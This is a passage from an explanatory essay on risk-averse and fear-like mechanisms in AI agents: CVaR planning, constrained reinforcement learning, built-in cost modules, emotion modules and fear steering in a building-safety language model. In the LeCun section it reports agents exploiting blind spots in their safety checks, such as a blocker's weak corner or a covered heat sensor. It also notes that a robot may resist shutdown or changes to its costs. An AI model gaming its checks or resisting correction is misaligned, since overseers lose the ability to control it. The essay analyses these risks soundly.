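Most tasks involve many choices, so the designer has to decide when to apply CVaR. Gagne and Dayan compare three forms. In the *fixed* form, the agent looks again at every step at the worst fraction α of all its possible futures. In the *precommitted* form, it does this once, at the start, and keeps to the best plan. In the *nested* form, it works backwards from the end, taking the CVaR of the last step, then the CVaR of the step before with that result included, and so on.

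Their main example sets α to 0.1 and has two decision points, A and B. At A, the agent can take a certain loss of 4 or a gamble that gives a reward of 2 nine times in ten and otherwise leads to B. At B, it can take a certain 0 or a gamble that gives a reward of 1 nine times in ten and −2 otherwise.

At A, the worst tenth of the agent's possible futures are the ones that pass through B. If it plans to gamble there, those futures average 0.7, which is better than 0, so it plans to gamble. But when a fixed-form agent reaches B, it considers the worst tenth of the futures that remain. For the gamble that is −2, so it takes the certain 0 instead. Such an agent is *time-inconsistent*, and someone who used its plan at A to predict its choice at B would be wrong.

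The nested form is consistent but can be extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan extend the example so that a further run of bad luck after B costs the agent 5, with a chance of one in 10,000 as seen from A. At each step, the nested agent treats the worst tenth of outcomes as certain, so at A it already counts on losing 5 and takes the certain loss of 4 instead.

*Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), by the same researchers, considers a series of gambles that each pay 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise. The table shows the value of the series at α = 0.1, calculated for up to four gambles.

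| Gambles in the row | Average total | CVaR of the total | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | −0.2 | −2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.42 | −3 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.88 | −4 |

Good and bad luck tend to even out over more steps, so the CVaR of the total rises. The nested value falls because it is calculated as if luck were bad at every step. Gagne and Dayan suggest that some extreme caution in people may come from judging each step separately, and that considering all the steps together might reduce it.

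### A risk level that behaves like a mood

The precommitted form is consistent and less extreme, but it needs extra memory. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) explains that the CVaR of a whole episode depends on everything that happens in it, so an agent can't compute it one state at a time as an ordinary learner does. The usual solution is to add a continuous variable to the state. In Gagne and Dayan's version, this variable is the risk level, which the agent updates after every step.

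Suppose each step along a path carries a 5 per cent chance of death, and the agent starts with α = 0.3. It is concerned with the worst 30 per cent of its futures, and the 5 per cent in which it dies on the first step are among them. If it survives that step, 25 of the remaining 95 per cent still belong to the worst group, so the new level is 25/95, or about 0.26. After another safe step it is 0.22. In general, if h is the chance of death and the agent survives,

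α′ = (α − h) / (1 − h).

Bad luck raises the level α. In the two-choice example, every future that reaches B was already in the worst tenth, so α goes from 0.1 to 1 when the agent gets there. The agent then chooses by the ordinary average, which is 0.7 for the gamble, and carries out its plan.

Two copies of this agent can therefore stand in the same place, with the same learned values, and act differently because one has been luckier. The risk level comes in degrees, lasts from one decision to the next and affects every choice, much as a mood does. It also has the form Q(s,a,e) from the first section, with α as the emotional state e. (A later section covers how an observer copes with a running state of this kind.)

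However, this mood works in the opposite direction to fear, making the agent more cautious after an escape and bolder after a misfortune. In a grid with a lava pit along the bottom, Gagne and Dayan's precommitted agent takes a fairly risky route at first and then, having survived, stays farther from the pit. They call this an inverted "house money" effect, after gamblers who take more risks with their winnings. Precommitted CVaR would therefore not make a robot warier after an accident.

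### Avoidance, worry and anxious people

Gagne and Dayan (2020), in *Avoidant behavior and pathological worry as optimal policies and optimal offline planning*, propose that avoidance and worry result from good planning by someone with an exaggerated dislike of risk. On this account, a person with a very low α avoids things because avoidance is the best policy by that standard, and worry is planning ahead of time, going over bad futures to look for ways to prevent them.

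The three forms of CVaR correspond to different kinds of avoidance. In another lava grid, the reward is 3 for reaching the goal, −2 for quitting and −15 for falling in. The agent may slip towards the lava on any move, and is twice as likely to slip when moving towards the goal. With α at 0.18, the nested agent in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* quits immediately. The fixed agent sets out and turns back after a slip. The precommitted agent keeps going even when it is right beside the lava, though it would quit if it had started there.

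A planner can also be too cautious without disliking risk, if it doubts its own future choices. Suppose a path ends in a harm of 10, and the agent can turn back at any point without penalty. An agent that trusts itself to turn back in time expects no loss until the last step. If it believes it will fail to turn back half the time, it expects a loss of 5 one step earlier, 2.5 the step before that, and so on, even in places that are safe. Other planning models account for the user's anxiety, for example to choose an itinerary that suits an anxious traveller.

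Gagne and Dayan tested their account on the choices of 792 people in a two-stage game with very small stakes. Adding CVaR improved the model's fit for 40 per cent of them, many of whom had an α below 0.2. In simulations, cautious agents also stayed longer with an option that had stopped giving rewards, because they were less certain about the alternative. The most cautious agent switched on trial 13, while the one that chose by averages switched on trial 10. Someone who saw only the choices could easily mistake this caution for stubbornness or slow learning.

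*Enhanced Risk Aversion, But Not Loss Aversion, in Unmedicated Pathological Anxiety* (Charpentier, Aylward and colleagues, 2017) provides a more direct test by comparing 25 people with generalised anxiety disorder with 23 healthy people. In some trials, participants could accept or refuse a coin toss between winning and losing money. In others, they chose between a coin toss for a win or nothing and a smaller sure win. Nobody could lose money in these trials, so turning down the toss showed a dislike of risk rather than of losses.

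The anxious group was more averse to risk than the healthy group (d = 0.72, a fairly large difference). Based on each group's average result, a coin toss for £10 was worth about £2.90 to the anxious participants and £4.50 to the healthy ones. Both groups gave losses about twice the weight of gains.

This result fits CVaR better than it fits fear of punishment. At a level of 0.8, CVaR values the £10 toss at £3.75, even though the player cannot lose money. The fear system in Mahajan and colleagues' model records only punishments, so it would not discourage the toss unless missing out on £10 counts as a punishment.

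However, the finding may not be reliable. *Risk and Loss Aversion and Attitude to COVID and Vaccines* (Ferrari, Alexander and Seriès, 2025) found the reverse in 115 people who did an adapted version of the task online. The more anxious participants weighted losses 2.5 times as heavily as gains, compared with 2.1 times for the others, and were no more averse to risk. The difference in loss weighting was statistically significant only when the researchers' model estimated the two groups separately. The researchers also told participants to win as much as possible and showed them the result of every gamble, which may have made everyone more willing to take risks. It is too early to say that anxiety amounts to a low α.

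### Capping harm separately from reward

*Constrained* reinforcement learning keeps harm out of the return altogether. The environment supplies a cost as well as a reward, and the agent has to

maximise V subject to C ≤ d,

where V is its expected return, C its expected total cost and d a cap that the designer chooses. A common method puts a price m on each unit of cost. The agent maximises V − mC, and the training program raises the price whenever the cost is over the cap and lowers it when the cost is under:

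m ← max(0, m + η(C − d)).

The step size η determines how quickly the price changes.

If average damage is capped at 0.3, the agent can't always take a route that does 0.5 of damage, however large the reward at the end. The best policy is then to take that route at random 60 per cent of the time and a harmless one otherwise. The cap therefore makes the agent less predictable, because even an observer who knew everything about it could forecast its route correctly only 60 per cent of the time.

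A cap on average harm can also allow a catastrophe. An agent that does no harm in 99 episodes and 2,000 units of harm in the hundredth averages 20 units per episode, which is within a cap of 25. Designers can avoid this by capping the CVaR of the harm, or by allowing no harm at all, as *SB-TRPO* (2025) does.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested seven safe learning methods and ordinary PPO on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They counted a policy as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. The last column of the table shows how often each method earned the highest reward of any safe policy.

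| Method | What it does about cost | Safe | Best safe reward, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Tells the agent how much of its cost budget is left | 25% | 1 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 |
| P3O | Increases a penalty when the agent breaks the cap | 71% | 8 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the price, with a faster-reacting controller | 79% | 1 |
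| FOCOPS | Limits each change to the policy | 83% | 6 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts the price as above | 96% | 2 |

PPOCost is the most similar to the fear penalties of the previous section, because it subtracts harm from reward at a fixed rate. On the easiest level, PPOCost and PPOLag were each safe in 88 per cent of tasks. On the hardest, PPOCost was safe in 25 per cent of tasks and PPOLag in all of them. A fixed penalty that is large enough for one task may be too small for another, but an adjustable one like PPOLag's can keep rising until the agent stays under the harm cap.

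PPOLag was safe but earned low rewards. Poor tuning may explain some of this, though it looks like mere avoidance. On a block-pushing task, changing one general setting raised the reward of PPOLag and two other methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81. Safety can also come with little loss of reward. In one episode of a navigation task, PPO reached 33 goals by driving straight through hazards, while CRPO reached 31 and went around most of them.

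These figures describe agents that have finished learning. Tomilin and colleagues also measured harm during training for four of the safe methods. On a task with a speed limit for a humanoid robot, all but FOCOPS exceeded the cap on harm at some point, although all four ended up within it. P3O's overshoot averaged more than the cap itself. Like an agent with intrinsic fear, a constrained learner has to do some harm before it can learn what to avoid.

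Agents that use CVaR have done well in some recent tests too. *DiffCVaR* (2026) describes a robot that learns to adjust its risk level as it moves through a crowd of obstacles. In a test with more obstacles than usual, the robot did far better than robots using ordinary reinforcement learning or an earlier CVaR controller.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Average return | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
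| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 42.4% | 57.6% | 1.40 | 5.85 |
| Earlier CVaR controller | 40.4% | 59.6% | 1.16 | 6.76 |
| DiffCVaR | 88.2% | 7.8% | 2.53 | 16.25 |

The new robot took almost three times as long as the ordinary learner, but it had far fewer collisions and a higher return, so it was more cautious by the first section's definition. The earlier controller's results show that CVaR alone does not make an agent safe. Caution does not always lower the return. *RAMAC* (2025) reports that on one simulated walking task, giving more weight to the worst outcomes also raised the average score, probably because disastrous runs had been common enough to pull it down.

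### Is fear just another name for this?

There is a good case that "fear" is only another name for a risk measure. Lipton and colleagues' intrinsic fear method subtracts λF from the reward, where F is the estimated danger and λ is its weight. Constrained learning also subtracts a weighted penalty. If that penalty is F, the methods differ only in how the weight is set: a designer chooses λ by hand, while constrained learning adjusts its weight automatically.

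If fear is an exaggerated sense of danger, its effects are also hard to tell apart from those of a low α. When a nested agent faces a chance h of death at each step, it acts as though the chance were h/α, so at α = 0.1 it treats a 5 per cent danger as 50 per cent. An agent that chose by average outcome but wrongly believed the danger to be 50 per cent would make the same choices. The balloon game from the second section has this kind of repeated risk, and *Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)* analyses it with both the nested and precommitted forms.

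Shen, Dayan and Langdon (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, modelled 26 mice exploring an unfamiliar object. Some soon approached it confidently, while nine never did. The model gave each mouse a risk level, α, and beliefs about how likely a predator was to appear, which it updated with experience. A mouse could be timid because of a low α or pessimistic beliefs, and which one applied could not be determined from its behaviour.

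In the same study, however, beliefs alone explained the behaviour of all the mice, while differences in α alone could not. Some mice acted as though short visits were safe and longer ones dangerous, a pattern that no single value of α produces. Unlike a fixed α, which applies the same standard everywhere, a learned signal can respond to particular places, times and cues. This flexibility matters when dangers are clustered, as in the first section's example.

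A separate fear signal may also learn about rare disasters better, because it can draw on a danger buffer, as in Lipton and colleagues, or on recorded examples, as in Sanchez and colleagues. An agent that relies on its own returns may never have encountered the worst outcome, or may have forgotten it.

None of this strictly requires fear. An engineer could add recorded accidents to a distributional learner's training data, replay them often, and let the learner's risk level change in response to cues, as the DiffCVaR robot's does to some extent. With enough of these additions, the risk-sensitive agent would contain an affect-like signal, even if nobody called it that. The useful question is whether training a separate danger signal works better than giving the same information to a risk-sensitive learner.

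To answer this question, researchers could compare four agents: one with a fear signal, one with CVaR at a fixed level, one with CVaR at a level that responds to cues, and one with a capped cost. All four would need the same network, labelled accidents and amount of tuning. The researchers would adjust each agent until all four earned about the same return, and then count catastrophes. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) uses suitable environments, in which the action with the best average is not the one with the best tail, and counts events such as bankruptcies and falls from a cliff. Tomilin and colleagues compared eight methods, none of which includes a fear signal. They also found that results from two or three training runs can be badly misleading, so each agent would need at least five.

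The environment should include a cue that danger has become more likely for a while, and the cue should later stop predicting danger. If the fear signal adds something, the agent that has it should have fewer catastrophes soon after the cue appears than the agent whose CVaR level responds to the same cue. If these two agents perform equally well and both beat the agent with a fixed CVaR level, the benefit comes from adjusting caution to the situation, which doesn't require a separate fear system.

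Another test would separate a dislike of risk from an exaggerated sense of danger. Shen and colleagues point out that risk aversion continues to affect behaviour after learning is complete, while mistaken beliefs should fade if the agent gets enough experience to correct them. An agent could play this section's first gamble until it knew the odds exactly. With α at 0.5, it would still take the safe 1, but if it had refused only because it overestimated the chance of losing 20, it would now take the gamble.

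## What do built-in costs and emotion modules add?

A risk measure affects behavior only when an agent is choosing what to do. An agent in the middle of a long job may not choose again until it finishes, which could be too late to respond to a danger such as a fire. The best-known early engineering argument for artificial emotion starts from this problem. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) argued that any system with several goals and limited time needs a mechanism that can interrupt it.

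### The case for an interrupt

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, tried to explain human behaviour by treating the mind as a computer that can do only a few things at once. Such a system can serve many goals by queuing them. If a robot's battery runs low while it is vacuuming, it can add recharging to the queue and finish vacuuming first. This works as long as the robot's needs take up little of its time and each one is queued early enough. With 20 minutes of charge, 15 minutes of vacuuming left and a charger three minutes away, the robot can finish and still reach the charger. But if the curtains catch fire, queuing fails because the fire can't be left for 15 minutes.

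An interrupt system therefore has to keep checking for urgent needs while the main work goes on, and be able to set that work aside. Simon lists three sources of urgency: sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs such as hunger, and memories that arouse anxiety. A bodily need grows with the time since the agent last met it, and interrupts the main work when it passes a threshold.

Simon thought that much of what people call emotion is this system at work. But his argument only supports the need for an interrupt, which can be much simpler than fear. A smoke alarm wired to the vacuum cleaner's off switch would meet both requirements. The cleaning robot from the first section doesn't need an interrupt, because it picks a new move at every step. The argument applies to agents that commit to long plans or think for a long time before acting.

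Simon also saw that an interrupt could make behaviour worse, because a persistent alarm can keep breaking off the response it triggered. A robot that needs two seconds to plan its escape, and starts again whenever the alarm sounds, will never move if the alarm sounds every second. Practice usually reduces these interruptions, as when a new cyclist gradually stops breaking off a conversation to watch the road. But if the agent fails to deal with the danger, it may react more hastily and less usefully the next time.

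### A cost built into the agent

Most of the agents described so far get their rewards and penalties from the environment. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes building the penalties into the agent. Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, calls the built-in penalty an *intrinsic cost*. The agent computes it from its own estimate of the situation and uses it to plan:

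1. A perception network turns sensor readings into an estimate of the current state.
2. A module called the actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A *world model*, a network that has learned how the world tends to change, predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module scores each predicted state, and the agent adds up the scores.
5. The actor adjusts the plan to lower the total, and the agent repeats the prediction and scoring until it has a plan with a low cost.
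6. The agent carries out the first action or two, observes the result and plans again.

The score of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), where IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …

IC is the intrinsic cost, a weighted sum of hard-wired terms for things like heat or low battery. TC is the critic, a network that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The agent stores past states with the intrinsic costs that followed them, then trains the critic to reduce the squared error [IC(s at a later time) − TC(s now)]².

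Suppose a robot can carry a tray past an open fire or take a longer route, and it plans only two steps ahead. On the short route, neither step does any damage, so the intrinsic cost is 0. But the critic has learned that burns tend to follow when the robot stands where the second step ends, so it adds 6. On the long route, each step has an intrinsic cost of 1 for energy, and the critic adds nothing. The robot takes the long route because its total cost is 2 rather than 6.

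LeCun's intrinsic cost includes "instinctive fears" of dangers that a robot could sense directly, such as extreme heat, electrical hazards and excessive force. The critic would produce fear of things that haven't happened yet. He expects agents built this way to "inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions".

The critic serves much the same purpose as the learned values of an ordinary reinforcement learner, and LeCun compares its training to a standard method. The world model adds more, because it could let an agent reject a dangerous action without having tried it.

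LeCun's paper proposes a design without testing it. Meta has since built world models of this general kind, including V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, which has planned a robot arm's movements by choosing actions that bring the predicted scene closer to a picture of the goal. Distance from a goal is a much simpler cost than a set of hard-wired fears, so this success is little evidence of whether the fears would work.

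### What does the fixed cost guarantee?

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside modification can cause "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". The agent then can't learn that burns are harmless, because training doesn't change the heat term. But the critic and the world model keep learning, so the agent could still forget that fires cause burns.

The fixed terms can also lose their effect. A module called the configurator sets their weights (u₁, u₂ and so on) to suit the task. If it sets the weight on heat to zero, the heat term remains but has no effect. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of his proposal, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists how to build and train it among the open problems. The fixed terms also depend on a perception network that learns. If further training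 changes how that network represents a burn, the same formula may no longer detect one.

The agent doesn't always use the cost to choose an action, either. Planning is slow, so LeCun gives the agent a faster mode in which a trained policy chooses an action directly, without the world model or the cost. The agent can train this policy to imitate its planner, so the cost still has an indirect influence. But the agent has the least time to plan in an emergency, which is also when a poor imitation would matter most.

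Even a cost that the agent always consults has to detect harm correctly. A simple sensor can detect a low battery, but LeCun also suggests making the agent find people's pain unpleasant and their praise rewarding. Engineers would probably have to train a network to recognise pain and praise, then freeze it. Freezing it would preserve its mistakes, and a ban on outside modification would stop anyone from correcting them.

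A planner makes these mistakes more dangerous because it searches for states with a low cost. Suppose the cost module fails to notice 1 per cent of dangerous states. An agent that wanders into danger by accident gets no warning one time in a hundred. Now suppose a planner considers 500 dangerous shortcuts, each of which would beat every safe plan if the danger went unnoticed. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one shortcut looks safe is

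1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

The planner then picks that shortcut. Real errors are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower, but the problem has occurred in practice. The Road Runner agent in an earlier section found the one corner of the screen where its blocker failed, by trial and error alone. LeCun's planner can calculate which changes to a plan would lower the cost fastest. Researchers use the same kind of calculation to construct images that fool image classifiers.

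A low cost can also come from a bad measurement. A robot that covers its heat sensor may lower its estimate of the heat without moving away from the fire. Because the total cost is a sum, other terms can outweigh any single penalty, even the one for breaking "hard-coded behavioral constraints" that Meta AI's summary includes. Keeping the cost function fixed guarantees that the formula for harm stays the same, but whether the agent avoids harm depends on the rest of the system.

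### Moods, attention and needs

Other designers leave the costs unchanged and use an emotion variable to change how the agent learns. Moerland and colleagues survey several such systems, including one that Schweighofer and Doya tested on a simulated pendulum and one that Hogewoning and colleagues tested in a maze. A simple version defines mood as the agent's recent average reward minus its long-run average, and uses mood to set the learning rate or the temperature T, which controls how randomly the agent acts.

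The designer has to decide whether a bad mood should raise or lower T. Raising T makes sense in a maze, because poor results suggest the agent should try something else. Near a cliff, the same rule would make the agent more random just after something had gone wrong. Lowering T would keep it to the moves it rates highest, which is safer if those ratings are right but could keep it repeating moves that fail.

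Mood can also change how an agent judges its chances. Scheutz, in *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, describes a robot that has to decide whether to keep asking people for directions in a noisy place. It has a positive mood P and a negative mood N, both between 0 and 1. Each failure raises N by a fixed fraction of the distance left to 1, each success raises P in the same way, and both fade with time. The robot values another attempt at

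u = (1 + P² − N²)pb − c,

where p is its basic estimate of the chance of success, b is the benefit and c is the cost of asking. Suppose p is 0.5, b is 10 and c is 2. In a neutral mood another attempt is worth 3. If each failure closes a fifth of the distance to 1, and fading is negligible, the robot gives up after seven failures in a row. If each closes only a twentieth, it gives up after 30.

A simple count of successes and failures would do this job at least as well. A robot that starts with a count of one success and one failure would estimate its chance of success at 1 in 6 after four more failures, and stop there. Scheutz concedes much of this, calling mood a "better-than-nothing stand-in" for a proper record of what worked. The mood mixes in unrelated events, so failing at some other task makes the robot less willing to ask for directions.

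Some systems use emotion to guide attention and memory. Li and colleagues describe Sigma, a program that directs its attention partly by how expected and how desirable things are, and NEMO, which reorders the steps of a plan according to its emotional state. They also report that a network that stored an emotional tone with each memory scored 51.1 per cent on one test and 89.3 per cent on another, compared with 46.1 and 80.0 per cent for a version without it. But the network's task was to recognise people's emotions, so the emotional tone was information about the answer. In a path planner by Sidler and colleagues, emotion clearly changed a robot's speed and how long it took to finish, but this doesn't show that the changes were useful.

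The case for agents that regulate internal needs is firmer. A hunger-like controller measures the gap between the agent's energy and a target level, and draws the agent towards food more strongly as the gap grows. Scheutz and Sloman (2001), in *Affect and Agent Control*, argue from simulations that such controllers can be useful in a range of environments and are likely to evolve there. Mutation could change how the simulated agents used their energy and water signals. According to Scheutz, every evolutionary run produced agents that were drawn more strongly to food and water as their supplies ran low.

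A similar need can make a physical robot careful. Li and colleagues mention iCub robots that move less, and more cautiously, as their batteries drain, and call this behaviour "anxiety-like". However, this caution protects the robot itself, and a robot that treats a loss of power as harm also has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

### Comparing agents with and without emotion

To find out whether an emotion module helps, researchers have to compare the agent with one that lacks it. Scheutz (2004), in *How to Determine the Utility of Emotions*, complained that builders of detailed emotion models typically didn't do this. He proposed varying the settings of both kinds of agent on the same task and comparing the full range of results, including the resources each agent uses.

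His demonstration used simulated animals that had to find food and water among competitors. Some had an "anger" controller, whose output A changed according to

dA/dt = A(gS − k).

S signals contact with another agent, g sets how strongly contact counts, and k sets how quickly anger fades. A higher anger level A made the agent more likely to fight. Scheutz varied how strongly both kinds of agent were drawn to water and to each other, and counted the survivors after 10,000 time steps, averaged over 40 runs. The angry agents had the best result, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p < 0.09). Scheutz also seems to have run this test on the best of many settings, which makes a lucky result more likely.

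The angry agents also had a fading memory of recent collisions, which the others lacked, and an ordinary counter might have helped just as much. Another of Scheutz's experiments supports this possibility. Some agents had a fixed tendency to avoid or seek conflict, which he describes as a mood-like disposition. Others had no such tendency but kept a tally of the conflicts they had won and lost, and used it to decide who should get the food. More of the agents with a tally survived, at every setting in the range he shows. Memory may explain both results, since the agents that had it did slightly better in the anger experiment, where they were the emotional ones, and much better in this one, where they were not.

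Scheutz's *The Evolution of Simple Affective States in Multi-Agent Environments* concludes that simple emotional states such as fear and anger are very likely to evolve in certain environments, but his later review of the same work says that fear-like states were likely to evolve and anger-like ones were not. He also found that groups did better in disputes over food when their members displayed their fear truthfully, but honest agents did worse once others could cheat.

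Simple emotional agents also beat agents that planned their routes once Scheutz counted the cost of planning. He divides performance by cost, which can favour an agent that fails more often but has a lower cost. For example, a planner that keeps 90 of 100 agents alive at a cost of 30 units would score 3, while an emotional controller that keeps 60 alive at a cost of 10 would score 6. This measure is reasonable for an animal that has to find the energy to run its brain, but poor for a safety engineer, who would usually accept more computing to prevent 30 deaths. Scheutz adds that most of these studies used a single overall figure for cost and did not measure its parts in detail.

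Lima and Martinho (2026) report a comparison in *Biomimetic Synthetic Somatic Markers in the Pixelverse*, using an agent they built around Damasio's hypothesis. Its world is a grid of nine cells, each on or off, and at every step each cell has a 30 per cent chance of switching. A grid counts as good if three or fewer cells are on. The agent sees only how many cells are on in each row. For each pattern of row counts, it keeps a marker that starts at 0, rises by 0.1 after a good result and falls by 0.1 after a bad one. If the marker is below −0.5, the agent resets the grid at random, which always counts as a bad result.

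Over 30 runs of 100 steps, the agent reset the grid 1.7 times per run on average and spent 26 per cent of its time in good grids. Lima and Martinho conclude that the markers produce "non-trivial adaptive behaviour" in this small world. But 130 of the 512 possible grids are good, and random switching produces every grid equally often in the long run, so an agent that never reset the grid would average 25.4 per cent. An agent that reset it whenever five or more cells were on would average about 32 per cent, counting the good grids that resets produce.

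The markers had little chance to work, because a marker needs six more bad results than good ones to trigger a reset, and the most common patterns each come up only about five times in 100 steps. Once a marker does trigger a reset, it can never recover, because every later visit to its pattern brings another reset and another bad result. Like the fearful agents in the T-maze, this agent stops collecting the experience that could show the marker is wrong.

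The comparison agents were also weak. One was supposed to reset at random as often as the marker agent, but Lima and Martinho report that it reset far more often. Another kept a grid only if the pattern had a good record. It reset on all 100 steps of every run, probably because its records started empty and resetting could never improve them. A Q-learning agent came close to the marker agent only after careful tuning. Lima and Martinho present the work as a minimal proof of concept and say its value in richer worlds is unknown.

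The table compares what the agents in these four experiments had to work with.

| Comparison | Better result | Equal information? | Equal tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger or no anger | Anger, narrowly | No, only angry agents tracked collisions | Yes, over the same settings |
| Fixed dispositions or a tally | Tally | No, only tally agents used past results | Yes, or better for the dispositions |
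| Simple emotion or planning | Emotion, after counting costs | No, only planners worked out routes | Unclear |
| Markers or Q-learning | Markers, by the reported measures | Yes | Unclear |

None of the four clearly gives both agents equal information and equal tuning. The results are compatible with Scheutz's conclusion in *Useful Roles of Emotions in Artificial Agents* (2004) that emotional control can improve performance "in some circumstances". But they don't show that the emotion was responsible, rather than the extra memory or a weak comparison agent. In their August 2025 survey, Li and colleagues rate standard measures for comparing emotion modules as "Absent", so the field still has no shared way to settle the question.

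### Bounded emotion

Li and colleagues think that narrow tools don't need emotion, but that highly autonomous systems may need some form of it. They would allow mild states that hold back harmful behaviour or prompt a change of strategy after repeated failure, but not unregulated anger or fear, which they think could make a system unstable. They propose a *bounded* design, in which the system or an outside controller can suspend an emotion module whenever its responses conflict with set safety goals.

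Two of the survey's authors, using a scale they made up, rate this safety governor as absent too, along with any means for a system to report its emotional state truthfully to an auditor. At least one of their ratings looks too harsh, because they also rate internal needs that drive self-preservation as absent, although Scheutz and Sloman had simulated agents with hunger and thirst in 2001. The rating of the governor is more believable, because the blocker and the fear boundary from an earlier section override dangerous actions but don't monitor an emotion module or switch it off.

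Li and colleagues' proposal conflicts with LeCun's. LeCun wants a cost that nobody can modify, so that the agent can't drift, while Li and colleagues want a module that people can disable if it goes wrong. A designer could perhaps satisfy both by letting authorised engineers change the cost while preventing the agent's own learning from changing it. The agent would also need to have no reason to resist the engineers' changes, and neither proposal explains how to ensure that.

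A governor also needs a good rule for when to act. Fear is likely to be strongest when danger is greatest, so a governor that suspends fear whenever it becomes intense could remove the agent's caution when it is most needed. The governor would have to distinguish justified alarms from false ones, which is again the problem of sensitivity. It would also need a safe fallback action suited to the agent, since stopping might be safe for a vacuum cleaner but not for a car on a motorway.

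## What does turning up fear or calm do to a language model?

Language models develop representations of emotions without being designed to, because they learn to predict text that people wrote, and doing that well requires representing how the people in the text feel. These representations also affect what a model does, and researchers can strengthen or weaken one while the model is running. This lets them change only the emotion and compare the same model's behavior with and without that change, which most of the experiments in the previous section didn't do.

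### Finding a fear direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an *activation*, a list of numbers that holds what the model has worked out so far. To find a fear direction, a researcher runs the model on many frightening examples and many neutral ones, averages the activations of each group at the same layer, and subtracts:

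v = average activation for fear − average activation for neutral.

*Steering* means adding some multiple of this direction to the model's activations while it does another task:

h′ = h + αv.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and frightening scenes averaged (3, 1) while neutral ones averaged (1, 1). The fear direction would be the difference, (2, 0). With α at 0.5, steering would add half of that, turning an activation of (1, 4) into (2, 4). A negative α subtracts the direction. Steering doesn't change the model's weights or instructions.

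Some researchers use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations into thousands of simpler features. They then build the direction from the features that respond to emotion. With either method, adding any large vector may disturb a model, so careful researchers also test a random vector of the same length and a vector for a different emotion.

The effect also depends on how strongly fear is turned up. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, one model had to name the emotion in photographs of people and scenes. When the strength of the fear signal, α, was set to 2, the share of photographs it called frightening rose from 5 to 60 per cent, but its accuracy fell from 61 to 37 per cent, when guessing would have scored 25. A signal this strong impairs the model's performance as well as making its answers more fearful, so only small values of α are useful.

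### Fear and unsafe buildings

In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Xiaoshan Zhou steered a system that judges whether buildings are safe after an earthquake. It runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text. The system writes a description of the damage from photographs of a building, compares it with past cases and inspection rules, and labels the building Green (safe to enter), Yellow (restricted) or Red (unsafe). Of the 65 buildings in the test, 37 were truly Red. The system labelled only 10 of those Red, and none of the other 28.

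Zhou took the fear direction from ordinary photographs that people had labelled with emotions. Zhou first removed any that showed disasters or damaged buildings, because the direction might otherwise have represented rubble rather than fear. The dose was half the direction's length, or about 7 per cent of the length of a typical activation. The counts in the table were calculated from the published rates.

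| Condition | Unsafe buildings labelled Red, of 37 | Other buildings labelled Red, of 28 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Random direction added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| No steering, lower threshold for Red | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

Adding the fear direction made the system much more likely to give a warning, and subtracting it stopped the warnings completely. Adding a happiness direction at the same strength produced only one more correct Red label. In the first section's terms, fear greatly lowered the criterion but did not improve sensitivity.

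The table makes the drop in sensitivity under fear look more certain than it is. The unsteered system made no false alarms, so the formula for d′ needs a small correction to give a finite answer. If it had made one false alarm, the same calculation would give it a d′ of 1.03, the same as under fear.

The ratio of 18 more unsafe buildings found to 10 false alarms depends on the mix of buildings in this test, more than half of which were unsafe. Suppose inspectors used the system in a town where 100 of 1,000 buildings were unsafe. At the same rates, turning up fear would lead the system to find about 49 more unsafe buildings and wrongly condemn about 321 safe ones, or between six and seven for each additional unsafe building found. That may still be worthwhile if a missed building could collapse on someone.

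An engineer could also lower the threshold without steering the model toward fear, by accepting a Red label at a lower probability. Zhou tried this with a threshold that produced as many Red labels as fear steering did. Steering got three more Red labels right. Zhou sees this as the practical case for steering, but three buildings out of 65 are weak evidence.

The effect came almost entirely from the first stage, in which the system described the photographs. When Zhou steered only that stage, the system found 17 of the 18 extra unsafe buildings, compared with one when Zhou steered only the final judgement. Adding fear and subtracting it both made the reported damage more severe on average, but they moved the final labels in opposite directions, so fear did more than make the descriptions more alarming. Steering also changed more than the system's threshold, because it disturbed facts that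 have nothing to do with danger. For example, agreement on the type of construction fell to 27 of the 65 buildings.

The result may not be specific to fear either. Every level of sadness Zhou tried made the model useless at recognising emotions, so the experiment can't show whether the effect comes from fear or from unpleasant emotion in general. Zhou also found 256 units that the model relied on to recognise fear in photographs. Amplifying them led to only one more correct Red label, so the parts of a model that recognise fear in others may not be the parts that would make it cautious.

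### Faces that look dangerous

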